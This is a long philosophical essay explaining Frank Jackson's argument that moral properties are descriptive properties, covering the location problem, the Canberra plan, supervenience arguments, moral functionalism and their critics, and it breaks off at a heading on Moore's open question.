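# Frank Jackson's location problem for moral properties

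## What the location problem is and why Jackson answers it by analysing concepts

The location problem, also called the placement problem, is the question of how properties such as truth, pain or moral wrongness fit into a world that someone could describe completely without mentioning them. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson made it the subject of *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), which covers mind, colour and, in its last two chapters, ethics. He argues that moral properties are descriptive properties, which means that words with no ethical content can pick them out. He also argues that we learn which descriptive properties they are by analysing what people mean when they call things right or wrong.

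Ethics is one of several subjects that raise the location problem. The philosopher Huw Price (1997), in *Naturalism and the fate of the M-worlds*, listed "the four Ms" whose standing looks doubtful in a scientific picture of the world: morality, modality (what is possible or necessary), meaning and the mental. Jackson developed his method on some of the other cases before applying it to morality, and it is easier to follow in those cases.

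### Serious metaphysics and entry by entailment

Jackson calls an account of what the world is like "serious metaphysics" if it covers everything in its domain using a limited list of basic ingredients. The usual example is physicalism, which allows only the kinds of thing that physics deals with. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a course handout on the book, also lists Descartes's dualism and Berkeley's idealism, so people who think physics leaves something out can do serious metaphysics too.

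The short list causes the trouble. Jackson's first example is meaning. When someone says "Grass is green" aloud, they produce a physical structure, a pattern of vibrations in the air. That structure is true, and part of it refers to grass. A physical account of the sound would give its frequency, its loudness and its causes in the throat and brain, but it would not contain the words "true" or "refers". Perhaps sentences do not have the properties of truth and reference, or perhaps the physical account already includes these properties under other names. A list of every object's mass and volume, for example, determines how dense each object is without using the word "density".

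Jackson turns the density idea into a test, which he calls entry by entailment. A property has a place in the basic account only if that account entails the truths about it, and one statement entails another when there is no possible world where the first is true and the second false. Defenders of the account must deny that any property failing this test exists. If a real property were neither included in the account nor settled by it, the account would be incomplete, and the metaphysics would fail by its own standard.

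Jackson's argument about physicalism and the mind starts with the idea of a minimal physical duplicate of our world, which is a world that copies everything physical in ours and adds nothing beyond what the copying requires. He holds that physicalism is true just in case every such world is a duplicate of ours in all respects. The complete physical story of our world is a statement that is true here and in the minimal physical duplicates and false everywhere else. If physicalism is right, every world where that story is true is a copy of ours in all respects, including minds. Any sentence about somebody's mind that is true in our world is then true in all those worlds too, so the physical story entails it.

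This is a supervenience claim. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The claim here is contingent. If Descartes was right about our world, a purely physical copy of it might contain no minds.

Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of the book, expects few people to object to entry by entailment as such. But the test may be too easy to pass. Jackson gives an example in a later chapter, *Physicalism and the A Priori*. Some theists think that God exists necessarily. If they are right, God's existence supervenes on everything, including the physical, but nobody would call these theists physicalists. Jackson now prefers to define physicalism as the view that we can specify mental properties without using mental concepts. Ethics has the same gap between settling the facts about a property and showing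 that it is nothing extra.

### From entailment to analysis

So far the argument concerns worlds and what is true in them. Concepts become relevant when a physicalist tries to show that an entailment holds. Suppose she wants to defend free will. She has to show that physical truths entail "he did it freely", so she first needs to know what would count as doing something freely. Jackson compares her to a bounty hunter, who is looking for a person but has to read the handbill to know whom to look for. She needs the ordinary conception of free action, since otherwise she will have found a place for something else with the same name. She finds it through what Jackson calls conceptual analysis, which is just asking which possible actions people would call free and looking for the hypothesis that makes best sense of their answers.

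*A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* uses Jackson's handbill comparison against him. A bounty hunter who has studied the handbill still has to find the man, so the comparison shows that analysis is needed but not how much it contributes. The handbill may also describe the man inaccurately. Jackson agrees that there is "nothing sacrosanct about folk theory", but he thinks that someone who throws out too much of it has changed the subject. That seems fair, but it shows only that ordinary beliefs about freedom limit what freedom could be, not that they define it. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, go further and deny that serious metaphysics needs conceptual analysis at all.

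Water looks like a plain counterexample to Jackson. Facts about H2O settle the facts about water, and it took chemistry to find that out. He replies with a short derivation, which Nakasone (2015), in *フランク・ジャクソン著『形而上学から倫理学へ 概念分析の擁護』*, sets out step by step:

1. H2O covers most of the Earth.
2. H2O is the watery stuff of our acquaintance.
3. So water covers most of the Earth.

"Watery stuff" is short for whatever fills the role of lying in seas and rivers, falling from the sky and being fit to drink. The step from 1 to 3 is necessary, if Saul Kripke was right that water could not have been anything other than H2O. But somebody could understand every word of 1 and 3 and not see that the step is good, because understanding "water" only requires knowing the role. With line 2 added, anyone who understands the words can draw the conclusion without further observation. Line 2 is an empirical discovery,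 but it is also a fact about H2O and its surroundings, and a physicalist thinks that the complete physical story already includes all such facts. So that story, together with a grasp of the word "water", is enough to work out where the water is. Jackson concludes that physicalists must also accept that, in principle, the truths about minds follow a priori (without appeal to further experience) from the physical truths.

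The derivation relies on a view about sentences like "water is H2O", which are necessary but had to be established by experiment. Jackson thinks there is only one kind of necessity and that each such sentence expresses two propositions. The first is the set of worlds that the sentence describes truly, given what its words actually pick out. The second is the set containing each world where the sentence would be true if that world turned out to be the actual one. For "water is H2O", the first proposition is necessary, but the second is contingent because the watery stuff might have turned out to be something else, which is why we needed chemistry.

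Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker attacked this approach in "Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap" (1999). They deny that anyone has an analysis of "water" or "life" that leads from microphysics to truths about water or life, and they deny that reduction needs one. In their view, scientists usually accept an identity, such as that between heat and molecular motion, for methodological reasons. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example that whoever first identified the evening star with the morning star probably did so because it made for a simpler overall theory. If reduction works like that, a physicalist could identify pain with a brain state without analysing the concept of pain. Block and Stalnaker also describe a woman who has never heard of molecules. Even with a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of water boiling, she can't deduce that the H2O is boiling,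 because for all she knows the stuff in her own kettle is a different chemical going through a different process.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, concede that "water" and "life" probably have no neat definitions, but reply that none is required. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell from this description alone that Smith doesn't *know* what he inferred, although four decades of work had produced no agreed definition of knowledge. Chalmers and Jackson start from a base with four parts: all the microphysical truths, all the truths about conscious experience, a statement that this is everything, and information about who the thinker is and what time it is. The woman with the kettle lacks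 the fourth part, which works like a "you are here" marker. Someone who had all four parts and the concept of water could, they argue, rule out every hypothesis on which the ordinary truths about water are false.

The point about definitions looks right, and it changes what Jackson is defending. "Analysis" now means an ability to judge cases given enough information, with or without a finished definition. Simplicity is harder to deal with. Even with all the facts in front of her, the woman may rely on a taste for simple theories when she concludes that water is H2O. If she needs no new observation to apply that taste, her conclusion is still a priori. But then it's unclear how much her conclusion depends on her concept of water, as opposed to general good sense about theories.

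The more important limit for ethics is that Chalmers and Jackson's argument covers only truths about everyday natural phenomena, not psychological, social or evaluative truths. They are inclined to think that their base implies all other truths too, but they say they have not shown this for morality. So their defence of the method does not extend to morality, the subject of Jackson's last two chapters.

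### The Canberra plan

The water derivation follows a method called the Canberra plan, after the Australian National University in Canberra, where many of its defenders worked. The first step, done from the armchair, is to state the role that everyday thought gives to a concept. The second, which usually falls to science, is to find out what in the world fills that role. *Why the Canberra plan won't help you do serious metaphysics*, by Majeed, traces the plan to two papers by David Lewis, from 1970 and 1972, and to Jackson's writing of the 1990s. Lewis supplied the technique for the first step, which is to write down everything a theory says with a term, replace the term with a variable, and let the term stand for whatever makes the result true. Majeed doubts that the plan can do what Jackson wants it to do.

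Jackson applies the same plan to colour. He takes it as a platitude that yellow is the property objects seem to present to us when they look yellow. He argues that presenting a property involves causing an experience of it, and that some complex of physical properties causes things to look yellow, so yellow is that complex. If things that look yellow had no interesting physical feature in common, Jackson would say that colour was an illusion. The second step of the plan determines whether we have to take this eliminative option, which he introduces at the start of the book.

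### The problem for ethics

When Jackson turns to ethics, he asks how moral properties fit into an account of the world in *descriptive* terms, which need not be the terms of physics. In the seminar notes *Jackson—Week 6*, Brandom (2006) describes this as a move from scientific naturalism to descriptive naturalism. The move widens the problem a good deal, because someone who believes in immaterial souls can describe them without moral words and so faces the location problem for ethics just as a physicalist does. The boundary of the descriptive is less clear. Jackson gives clear cases, is willing to leave out any word that looks suspect, and treats "honest" as borderline.

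The supervenience claim also changes. For the mind, it was a contingent claim about our world and its copies, but for ethics Jackson says that *any* two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically, and that we know this a priori. If two acts differ in moral standing, something else about them or their circumstances must differ too. Jackson tries to prove from this supervenience claim that moral properties are descriptive properties.

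The location problem depends on cognitivism, the view that moral sentences ascribe properties and can be true or false. Brandom illustrates this with commands. "Shut the door" can't be true or false, so nobody asks which facts make it true, and commands have no location problem. If "Stealing is wrong" is a command in disguise, then wrongness has no location problem either, but Jackson assumes that the sentence is not a command.

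The rival answers reject different parts of Jackson's view. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson deny the assumption that moral sentences ascribe properties. They treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes or commands, which leaves no moral properties to locate. Error theorists accept the assumption but eliminate moral properties, holding that nothing has them. Non-naturalists, following G. E. Moore, hold that moral properties are real but of their own kind, and that only moral words can pick them out. The Cornell realists, whose work Nolan (2017) surveys in *Methodological Naturalism in Metaethics*, agree with Jackson that moral properties are descriptive but deny that anyone can analyse moral words in descriptive terms. They expect us to learn about rightness much as biologists learned about viruses, by finding the theory that explains most.

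### Price's objection

Price thinks the placement problem arises from an assumption about language. Philosophers assume that the word "wrong" must stand for something because people use it, then look for that thing in the world science describes and can't find it. Price calls this assumption representationalism and would drop it. The placement problem then no longer arises, as *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* summarises his view, and a naturalist can instead ask why creatures like us talk in this way.

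Price's 1999 lecture "Location, Location, Location", which he reprints in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (2026), illustrates such an inquiry. Our use of "red" depends on our visual systems. One kind of theory puts that dependence into the content of what we say, so that "That's red" is partly about how things affect our eyes. Another kind treats it as a fact about when people say "red", not as part of what they are saying. We can give the second kind of theory for moral words too. Price suggests that normative facts may seem unlike other facts because normative talk has a distinctive role in our lives, and that we needn't suppose it describes a distinctive part of the world.

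Price also thinks that the location problem can't be stated without relying on the things it is about. If we get from the word "wrong" to a property by way of reference, reference has to be a substantial relation. Lawler and Orlando (2014), who criticise Price, quote him on this point. Yet truth and reference were Jackson's first examples of things that need a place. Price (1998), in *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism*, asks whether the Canberra plan is circular here, since anyone who looks for what the word "reference" refers to is already relying on reference.

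Jackson's first point is that his problem was always conditional on moral sentences saying how things are. If they don't, there is nothing to locate. His second point comes from *Physicalism and the A Priori*, where his target is Block rather than Price. Jackson says that questions such as whether an object can be two colours at once, or whether freedom is compatible with determinism, are about things and properties, and that the words we use to ask them are secondary. On this view we could begin with the act of stealing and ask what it is like, without first needing a theory of reference. Price (2014) calls this starting point the material conception of the problem and treats it separately from the linguistic one.

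Starting from properties works well for shape, because hardly anyone doubts that shape is a property. It works less well for wrongness, because Price is asking whether "wrong" stands for a property in any substantial sense. Jackson's answer is therefore only as strong as his cognitivism, which he takes as a premise in the book.

### Smith's change of mind

Michael Smith was a student of Jackson's and later a colleague of both Jackson and Lewis. His book *The Moral Problem* (1994) used a method much like theirs. It spelled out the folk conception of morality, then checked whether anything in the world fits it. In his retrospective *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still wants a naturalistic account of value but no longer gives the folk conception the main role. He used to hold that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him had misunderstood a concept they all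 shared. He now allows that folk moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined, and regards metaethics as a contribution to fundamental metaphysics, the study of the world's basic structure.

Smith also says the second half of the old plan failed. In the book, something was worth wanting for its own sake only if every possible ideal reasoner would end up wanting it. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each weigh all the other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We couldn't say which of them reasoned badly unless we already knew what is worth wanting, and we were supposed to learn that from the convergence of ideal reasoners.

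Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, and they can do this well or badly, so Smith thinks that the kind *agent* has a built-in standard of success. He hopes to derive from that standard moral requirements that bind every reflective agent, whatever ordinary people mean by "right".

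## The argument that moral properties are descriptive properties

Jackson's argument begins with the supervenience of the moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If we hold fixed how much he took, how he took it, the trust his customers placed in him and everything that happened as a result, it seems that no second act could match his in all these ways and not be wrong. For rightness, the argument goes like this:

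1. Any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically.
2. Each possible right act has a complete descriptive account, which covers its own features and its relations to everything else in its world.
3. If we join all these accounts with "or", we get one very long predicate, which is descriptive because all its parts are.
4. By supervenience, the long predicate applies to all the right acts and to nothing else, in every possible world.
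5. Predicates that apply to exactly the same things in every possible world ascribe the same property.
6. So rightness is a descriptive property.

Every right act satisfies the long predicate because its own description is on the list. No wrong act satisfies it, because such an act would match a right act in every descriptive respect but differ from it morally, which supervenience rules out.

A toy case makes the construction easier to follow. Suppose acts differ only in whether they keep a promise, cause pain and have the consent of the person affected. That gives eight types, and we can suppose that six of them are right:

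| Keeps a promise | Causes pain | Has consent | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |

The long predicate has six parts, one for each right type. They come in pairs that differ only over the promise, so we can leave promises out. This leaves "painless with consent, or painless without consent, or painful with consent", which is equivalent to "painless or consented to". Someone who had never heard the word "right" could use that phrase to pick out all the right acts.

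Real acts differ in far more than three ways, and the list describing them may be infinite. Jackson expects right acts to share a simpler descriptive pattern, but his argument doesn't require one.

### From worlds to acts

The toy case works only because acts of the same type never differ morally. Suppose two acts both keep a promise, cause pain and have consent, yet one is right and the other wrong. A list that includes their type covers a wrong act, and a list that omits it misses a right one, so no selection from the eight types picks out all and only the right acts.

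Jackson's supervenience premise compares whole worlds. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that it therefore doesn't entail that moral and descriptive predicates are coextensive. Stronger supervenience claims would entail this, but he finds them more doubtful.

The gap appears in an imagined world whose two halves match in every descriptive detail. In each half, somebody tells the same lie to the same sort of friend for the same reasons, but one lie is right and the other is wrong. This is consistent with Jackson's premise as long as every world with the same descriptive nature also contains one right lie and one wrong one. But the two lies share all their descriptive properties, including their relations to everything around them. Any descriptive predicate that applies to one therefore applies to the other, so none can match "is right".

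Jackson first gives his argument for whole sentences, such as "somebody told a lie that was right", and there it still works. He then says that the same reasoning applies to predicates. Schmitt and Schroeder (2009), in *Supervenience Arguments Under Relaxed Assumptions*, point out that this requires a stronger premise, called strong supervenience, which says that any two *things*, in any possible worlds, that share all their descriptive properties share all their moral properties. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, describes another repair, which Robert Stalnaker used in his version of the argument. Its premise is that any one-to-one matching between the contents of two worlds, or of a world with itself, that preserves all descriptive properties and relations must also preserve the moral ones. Swapping the two halves of the symmetrical world is such a matching,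 so the two lies must have the same moral standing.

Either repair seems easy to accept in ethics. The thought about the bank manager was already about acts, and anyone who finds it convincing is unlikely to call one lie right and its exact counterpart wrong. But Jackson can't just appeal to consensus. Roberts notes in *the truth in the truth in particularism* that almost all metaethicists accept something like supervenience, but that there may be no single thesis they all accept.

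The argument also assumes that the same worlds are possible from the standpoint of every world. Ralph Wedgwood rejects this. Suppose two worlds are both possible relative to ours but not relative to each other. An act with a certain full description could be right in one and wrong in the other without breaking any rule that compares a world only with those possible relative to it. We then couldn't say whether the description belongs on the list. Schmitt and Schroeder agree that this would block Jackson's construction. But Wedgwood would also have to deny that supervenience holds across all the worlds possible relative to ours, and they find that denial especially hard to believe.

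### Is the long predicate descriptive?

Brandom at first dismissed the argument because of the size of the list. Jackson numbers the worlds one, two and so on, but if particles can be anywhere along a line, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers. Brandom withdrew the objection when others pointed out that logicians have well-behaved languages with sentences of any infinite length. He still doubts that it makes sense to ask how anyone would use such set-theoretic constructions to describe something.

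Leuenberger has a more serious objection about size. However many duplicates of David Lewis we choose, there seems to be a possible world with more. If worlds have no maximum size, there may be too many descriptions to form a set, and even in the infinitary languages, "or" can only join sentences that form a set. He compares this to trying to say in elementary logic that a table has as many knives as forks. The list "one of each, or two of each, or three of each" never ends, and elementary logic allows only finite lists. Leuenberger then constructs an artificial relation that supervenes on others although no formula in these infinitary languages defines it. This is a good objection to the general inference from supervenience to reduction, and it grants Jackson's premise about the identity of properties. But it doesn't show that rightness has no descriptive equivalent, since the size of worlds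 makes no difference if a short phrase like "painless or consented to" covers all the right acts.

Some critics deny that a long "or" predicate ascribes any single property. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, gives the example of a green circle and a red square. Both are "green or square", but they don't resemble each other in that respect, since one is green and the other is square. Bart Streumer, who defends Jackson's argument in a 2008 article and in his book *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), replies that we can't infer a property's structure from a predicate's structure. That seems right, since "equilateral, isosceles or scalene" lists three things but picks out the triangles, which have something in common.

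Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, grants that there is such a property but doubts that it is descriptive. His first test is that a property belongs to a kind only if the vocabulary of that kind is enough to pick it out. We can pick out electrons in the language of physics, for example. But nobody could compile the list of right acts without first knowing which acts are right, so he thinks the long predicate depends on moral knowledge. Adding the finished predicate to our descriptive vocabulary would not show that the property is descriptive, because the same move would make any property count as descriptive.

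This test seems to conflate how we find a predicate with what it means. We used moral assumptions to fill in the last column of the table, but "painless or consented to" contains no moral word. Streumer counts a property as descriptive if a descriptive predicate can ascribe it, so it doesn't matter how we compiled the list.

Majors's second test, which is harder to meet, is that the things that have the property must share something discernible at the descriptive level. Stratton-Lake makes a similar point using Henry Sidgwick's account of pleasure. Sidgwick thought that the pleasures of food, art and company feel nothing alike and share only being desirable. If so, "pleasant" and "desirable feeling" apply to the same feelings in every world, and we may grant that they ascribe one property. But this property looks evaluative, even though the descriptive word "pleasant" picks it out. If right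 acts have only their rightness in common, rightness could likewise be an evaluative property that a descriptive term picks out.

Right acts have something descriptive in common if the right act is always the one that maximises happiness, but they may not if W. D. Ross was correct that several independent duties make acts right. Streumer denies that the nature of rightness could depend on which moral theory is true, and he bases a second argument on this denial. If the happiness theory is true, "right" and "maximises happiness" are necessarily coextensive, so rightness is descriptive. But whether rightness is descriptive depends on what rightness is, not on which acts are right. So it is descriptive whichever theory is true.

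This argument needs neither supervenience nor an infinite list. Stratton-Lake answers that the dependence can be reversed, so that which moral theories are true depends on what rightness is. Moore once defined rightness as producing the best outcome. If that definition were correct, every theory that permits a worse outcome would be false. The truth of a claim about the nature of rightness can therefore be tied to the truth of a moral theory.

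### When two predicates ascribe one property

The premise that necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property has attracted the most criticism. In the standard counterexample, the equilateral triangles are exactly the equiangular ones in every possible world. Majors thinks being equilateral and being equiangular are plainly two properties, since sides are not angles. Jackson says these are two ways of thinking about a single property. He and Streumer also argue that we can invent endless predicates that apply to the same things in every world, and that a separate property for each would give us absurdly many properties. Their opponents can reply that only *some* of these predicates ascribe different properties, but then they need a principle for telling which.

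Elliott Sober argues that two properties can differ in their causal powers even if, necessarily, whatever has one has the other. In his example, one machine detects closed figures with straight sides and another detects anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. Sober argues that having three sides sets off the first and having three angles sets off the second, so the properties have different powers and must be different. Jackson replies that the machines may respond to different parts of the triangle, but it doesn't follow that having three sides and having three angles are different ways for a figure to be.

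Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, tries to get past these clashes of intuition with Leibniz's law, which says that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Properties have properties too (redness, for example, is a colour), so we can ask whether rightness and the long descriptive property share all of theirs. Non-naturalists have always thought that they don't, and Suikkanen gives three differences:

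- Once I know that I have made no promise to the contrary and that no disaster will follow, I can tell by reflection that typing a paper is permissible. To find out whether my typing satisfies the long predicate, I would have to discover every natural fact about it.
- An act is right *because* of some of its other features, such as making people happy. It satisfies the long predicate only in the logical sense in which grass is green or blue because it is green.
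- Rightness matters in itself to what we should do, while a natural property matters only because of some further fact about it.

If any of these differences is real, the two properties are distinct, even though the same things have both in every possible world. Suikkanen concludes that Jackson faces a dilemma. He can assume that the differences are not real, but that begs the question against non-naturalists. Or he can argue separately that moral properties are not non-natural, but then he no longer needs the argument from supervenience. Suikkanen sees one way to avoid the dilemma, which is to treat a property as a function that assigns a set of objects to each world. Properties that apply to the same objects in every world are then the same function, so they can't differ. But this theory also counts any random selection of objects as a property, so it needs a defence before Jackson's argument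 can rely on it.

Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that the three differences belong to our *concept* of rightness and not to rightness itself. This works well for the difference in how we find things out. I can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H2O in it, and nobody infers from this that water and H2O are different substances. The suggestion works less well for the other two differences. When a non-naturalist says that an act is right because it makes people happy, she is talking about the act, and Suikkanen thinks it is a category mistake to treat this as a claim about the concept.

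Derek Parfit also objected to the identity premise, in *On What Matters* (2011). His example was the number 2, which is the only prime that is even and is also what we get when we take the positive square root of 4. He argued that these seem to be different properties, although no other number could have either. He also held that no natural property could be normative. In a 2017 reply, which Stratton-Lake quotes, Jackson called necessary coextension a "strong but not apodictic" (that is, not conclusive) reason to identify ethical with natural properties. This concession makes the last step of the argument a judgement about which view is more plausible, and that judgement depends largely on three further considerations that Jackson gave in his book.

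Jackson's first argument is that we can explain in purely descriptive terms when speakers say "right", so nothing in their usage would show that they mean some extra property. Majors replies that such an explanation belongs to psychology, and nobody thought that psychology needed moral properties. Jackson also argues that extra moral properties would be idle. If an act will kill many people and save nobody, we don't need to check for a further property before we rule it out. But as Suikkanen points out, we don't need to check whether the act satisfies an infinitely long descriptive predicate either.

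Jackson's third consideration is his best. It would be absurd to give every descriptive property a moral double, so non-naturalists have to explain why only some have one. Majors compares this to geology, where some arrangements of physical properties correspond to geological properties and others don't, and nobody finds this mysterious. But the comparison may help Jackson more than his critics, because many people think geological properties are nothing over and above physical properties. Suikkanen gives a better answer, which is that a descriptive property has a moral double only if every act that has it also has features that give us reasons, and that it is the job of ethics to find out which features those are.

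### Williamson's anti-reductive version

Timothy Williamson accepts the identity premise. The general theory behind it is intensionalism, on which two properties are the same if they have the same extension in every possible world. Fine and Williamson (2026) debated this theory at Oxford. Williamson applies it to ethics in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) and takes the same view in his book *Good as Usual* (2025). He accepts that having three sides just is having three angles. The words "furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, but someone could learn them at different times of year and never realise this. He thinks that "three-sided" and "three-angled" likewise differ only in how we think with them.

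Williamson defends intensionalism because it is simple and has worked well in mathematics and the study of meaning. He thinks theories that draw finer distinctions have so many adjustable parts that they can fit almost any data. This defense gives Jackson a better answer to the charge of begging the question, because it supports the identity premise on grounds outside ethics. A non-naturalist who rejects that premise has to argue against a general theory of properties.

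Yet Williamson calls his view of value "anti-reductive", in a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). Clarke-Doane accepts that moral realism is easy to establish on this view but denies that it settles what to do. To see why Williamson calls the view anti-reductive, suppose that torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong. Then "tortures children for fun" and "wrongly tortures children for fun" apply to the same people in every world, so they ascribe the same property, though only the second phrase contains a moral word. For Williamson, this no more shows that the property is really non-normative than that it is really normative, because the distinction applies to words and not to what they stand for. He even accepts that the wrongness of torture for fun is the same state of affairs as 7's being prime, since both hold in every world, though nobody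 would call this a reduction of ethics to arithmetic.

Jackson defines a descriptive property as one that non-ethical words can pick out, and a moral property as one that ethical words can pick out. A property that both kinds of words can pick out is therefore both descriptive and moral. If the rest of the argument works, a complete descriptive account leaves out no moral property, which is what Jackson needs to solve the location problem. The argument does not give a reason to think that descriptive words convey what the property is like better than moral words do.

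### Other uses of the argument

As Brandom notes, the expressivist Simon Blackburn uses the same reasoning to argue against Jackson's cognitivism. Blackburn accepts that if moral sentences ascribe properties, those properties must be descriptive because of supervenience. But he thinks they can't be descriptive, so he concludes that moral sentences don't ascribe properties.

Allan Gibbard accepts Jackson's conclusion that moral properties are descriptive properties, but denies that moral words have descriptive meanings. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he imagines someone with a plan for every possible situation, who will do one act in the first, another in the second, and so on. An act is then the thing to do just when it has the property of being the first act in the first situation, or the second act in the second, and so on. Gibbard says that this property is natural, but he also says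 that someone who calls an act the thing to do is planning to do it rather than describing it.

Streumer extends the argument from moral properties to all normative ones, including reasons for belief. He then argues separately that normative properties can't be descriptive. If both arguments work, there are no normative properties, since they would have to be both descriptive and not descriptive. Every simple claim that an act is right or that we have a reason to do something is then false, so we have no reason to believe Streumer's theory. He thinks nobody can believe it, and he counts this in its favour. Stratton-Lake replies that if we must give up either the identity premise or our belief that rape is wrong, we should give up the premise. Jackson could agree, since by 2017 he no longer treated necessary coextension as conclusive evidence that properties are identical.

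## Defining moral terms by their role in everyday morality

Even if the argument from supervenience works, it shows only that rightness is some descriptive property, not which one it is or how the word "right" came to stand for it. Nobody learned the word by going through an infinite list of right acts. Jackson therefore needs an account of moral words that gives them meanings ordinary speakers could have learned.

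Jackson developed his account, moral functionalism, with the philosopher Philip Pettit. It follows a theory about words for mental states, on which "pain" means roughly the state that injury causes and that makes people wince and want it to stop. On Jackson and Pettit's account, moral words likewise get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the network of moral beliefs, inferences and links to action that ordinary people share.

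### Three kinds of clause

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) divide folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong" and "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral matters with each other. One candidate is that an agent ought to do whatever is best among the available options. Some people reject this as too demanding, but they probably accept that doing the best is always permissible, which is also an internal role clause. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

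Arguments about utilitarianism involve all three kinds of clause. Critics object that the theory sometimes allows us to punish the innocent (an input clause), that it requires us to do what is best however onerous (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live up to it (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit say that if utilitarians could answer all these objections it would be "game over", because they would have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning. But a non-naturalist would also expect the debate to go like this, because she can treat our considered judgements as the best evidence about what is right without thinking that they fix what "right" means.

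Their account of how we learn moral words is more persuasive. Parents point children to examples of good and bad behaviour, show them how to reason about it, and make clear how they expect them to act on that reasoning. An English speaker and a Croatian speaker can both learn this way and end up meaning the same thing by "morally good" and "moralno dobro", although neither intended to mean what the other means.

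A common objection is that the meaning of "impermissible" stays the same while we argue about whether all intentional killing outside self-defence is impermissible, so the meaning can't depend on the answer. Jackson and Pettit ask what else would fix the meaning. Intending to use a word as other people do is not enough, since that leaves open what they mean by it.

### The definition

The definition applies Lewis's technique from the Canberra plan to all the moral terms at once:

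1. Join all the clauses of folk morality with "and". Call the result T(M1, …, Mn), where M1 to Mn are the moral terms.
2. Replace each moral term with its own variable. The result, T(x1, …, xn), contains no moral words.
3. Say that some properties fit: there are x1, …, xn such that T(x1, …, xn). This is the Ramsey sentence of folk morality.
4. Define each moral term by its place. If xi replaced "right", then y is right if and only if there are x1, …, xn such that y has xi and T(x1, …, xn).

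Suppose that folk morality had only two moral terms, "right" and "wrong", and four clauses:

| Kind of clause | With moral words | With variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Keeping a promise is typically right | Acts of keeping a promise typically have x1 |
| Input | Killing is typically wrong | Killings typically have x2 |
| Internal role | No act is both right and wrong | No act has both x1 and x2 |
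| Output | People tend to avoid acts they believe are wrong | People tend to avoid acts they believe have x2 |

An act is then right if and only if there are properties x1 and x2 such that the act has x1 and everything in the last column is true. An act is wrong if and only if there are properties x1 and x2 such that the act has x2 and everything in the last column is true. Each definition refers to both properties, but neither is circular, because neither contains the word "right" or "wrong".

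The last column describes a role without saying what fills it. Robinson (2008), in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, quotes Jackson's view that we know a priori only that right acts have "whatever property it is that plays the rightness role in mature folk morality". Jackson uses "rightness" to name the property that fills the role, not the role itself. If raising overall happiness fills the role, rightness is raising overall happiness, just as water is H2O because H2O fills the watery role.

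The definition also seems to explain why the moral supervenes on the descriptive, a premise of the earlier argument. If a descriptive property fills the rightness role, two acts alike in all descriptive respects either both have it or both lack it. But van Roojen (1995), in a review of an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit, asks what justifies requiring the property that fills the role to be descriptive, if folk morality doesn't require this. A follower of Moore could accept the definition and say that an irreducibly moral property fills the role.

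Jackson and Pettit reply that the definition picks out the property that fills the role without using moral words, so it can't be a property that only moral words pick out. This seems too easy, because it would make Moore's own property descriptive as soon as it filled the role. Their better argument is that Mooreans can't easily explain how one person's word "right" came to pick out the same special property as another person's.

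### Mature folk morality

Current folk morality can't serve as T, because it probably contains contradictions, and no properties can satisfy an inconsistent theory. For example, people give conflicting answers to different versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save several. So Jackson uses mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after enough debate and critical reflection. One model he uses for this process is John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

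Jackson bets that people who did this would end up with a single theory. If they wouldn't, he says, we must read his definitions as relative to different moral communities. Jackson and Pettit point out that people who write books on ethics must think they have some chance of convincing their readers. But this shows only that many people hope for convergence, and Jackson and Pettit admit that the hope may be vain. Smith has given up his own bet that ideal reasoners would converge.

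Robinson instead worries that a theory nobody has yet worked out may not fix what people mean today. An author can say in the preface that some claims in the book are surely false and still be committed to each of them. Similarly, someone can expect reflection to change their moral views without already using "right" to mean whatever it will mean in the final theory. Robinson adds that people may disagree about which kinds of reflection count. If a consensus came from propaganda, for example, Jackson wouldn't want it to define rightness.

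Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, argues that Jackson can't exclude such cases by requiring the debate to be "open and fair" if those words are normative, because the definition is supposed to contain no normative words. Jackson could instead list descriptive conditions, such as having more information and avoiding contradictions. He would then have to show that ordinary speakers already accept that reflection under those conditions settles what they mean.

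Hatzimoysis also thinks that tying moral truth to a consensus is incompatible with realism. This objection is weaker, because the consensus fixes only the role. Everyone could still be wrong about whether a particular act has the property that fills the role, for instance because nobody noticed who got hurt.

### Moore's open question

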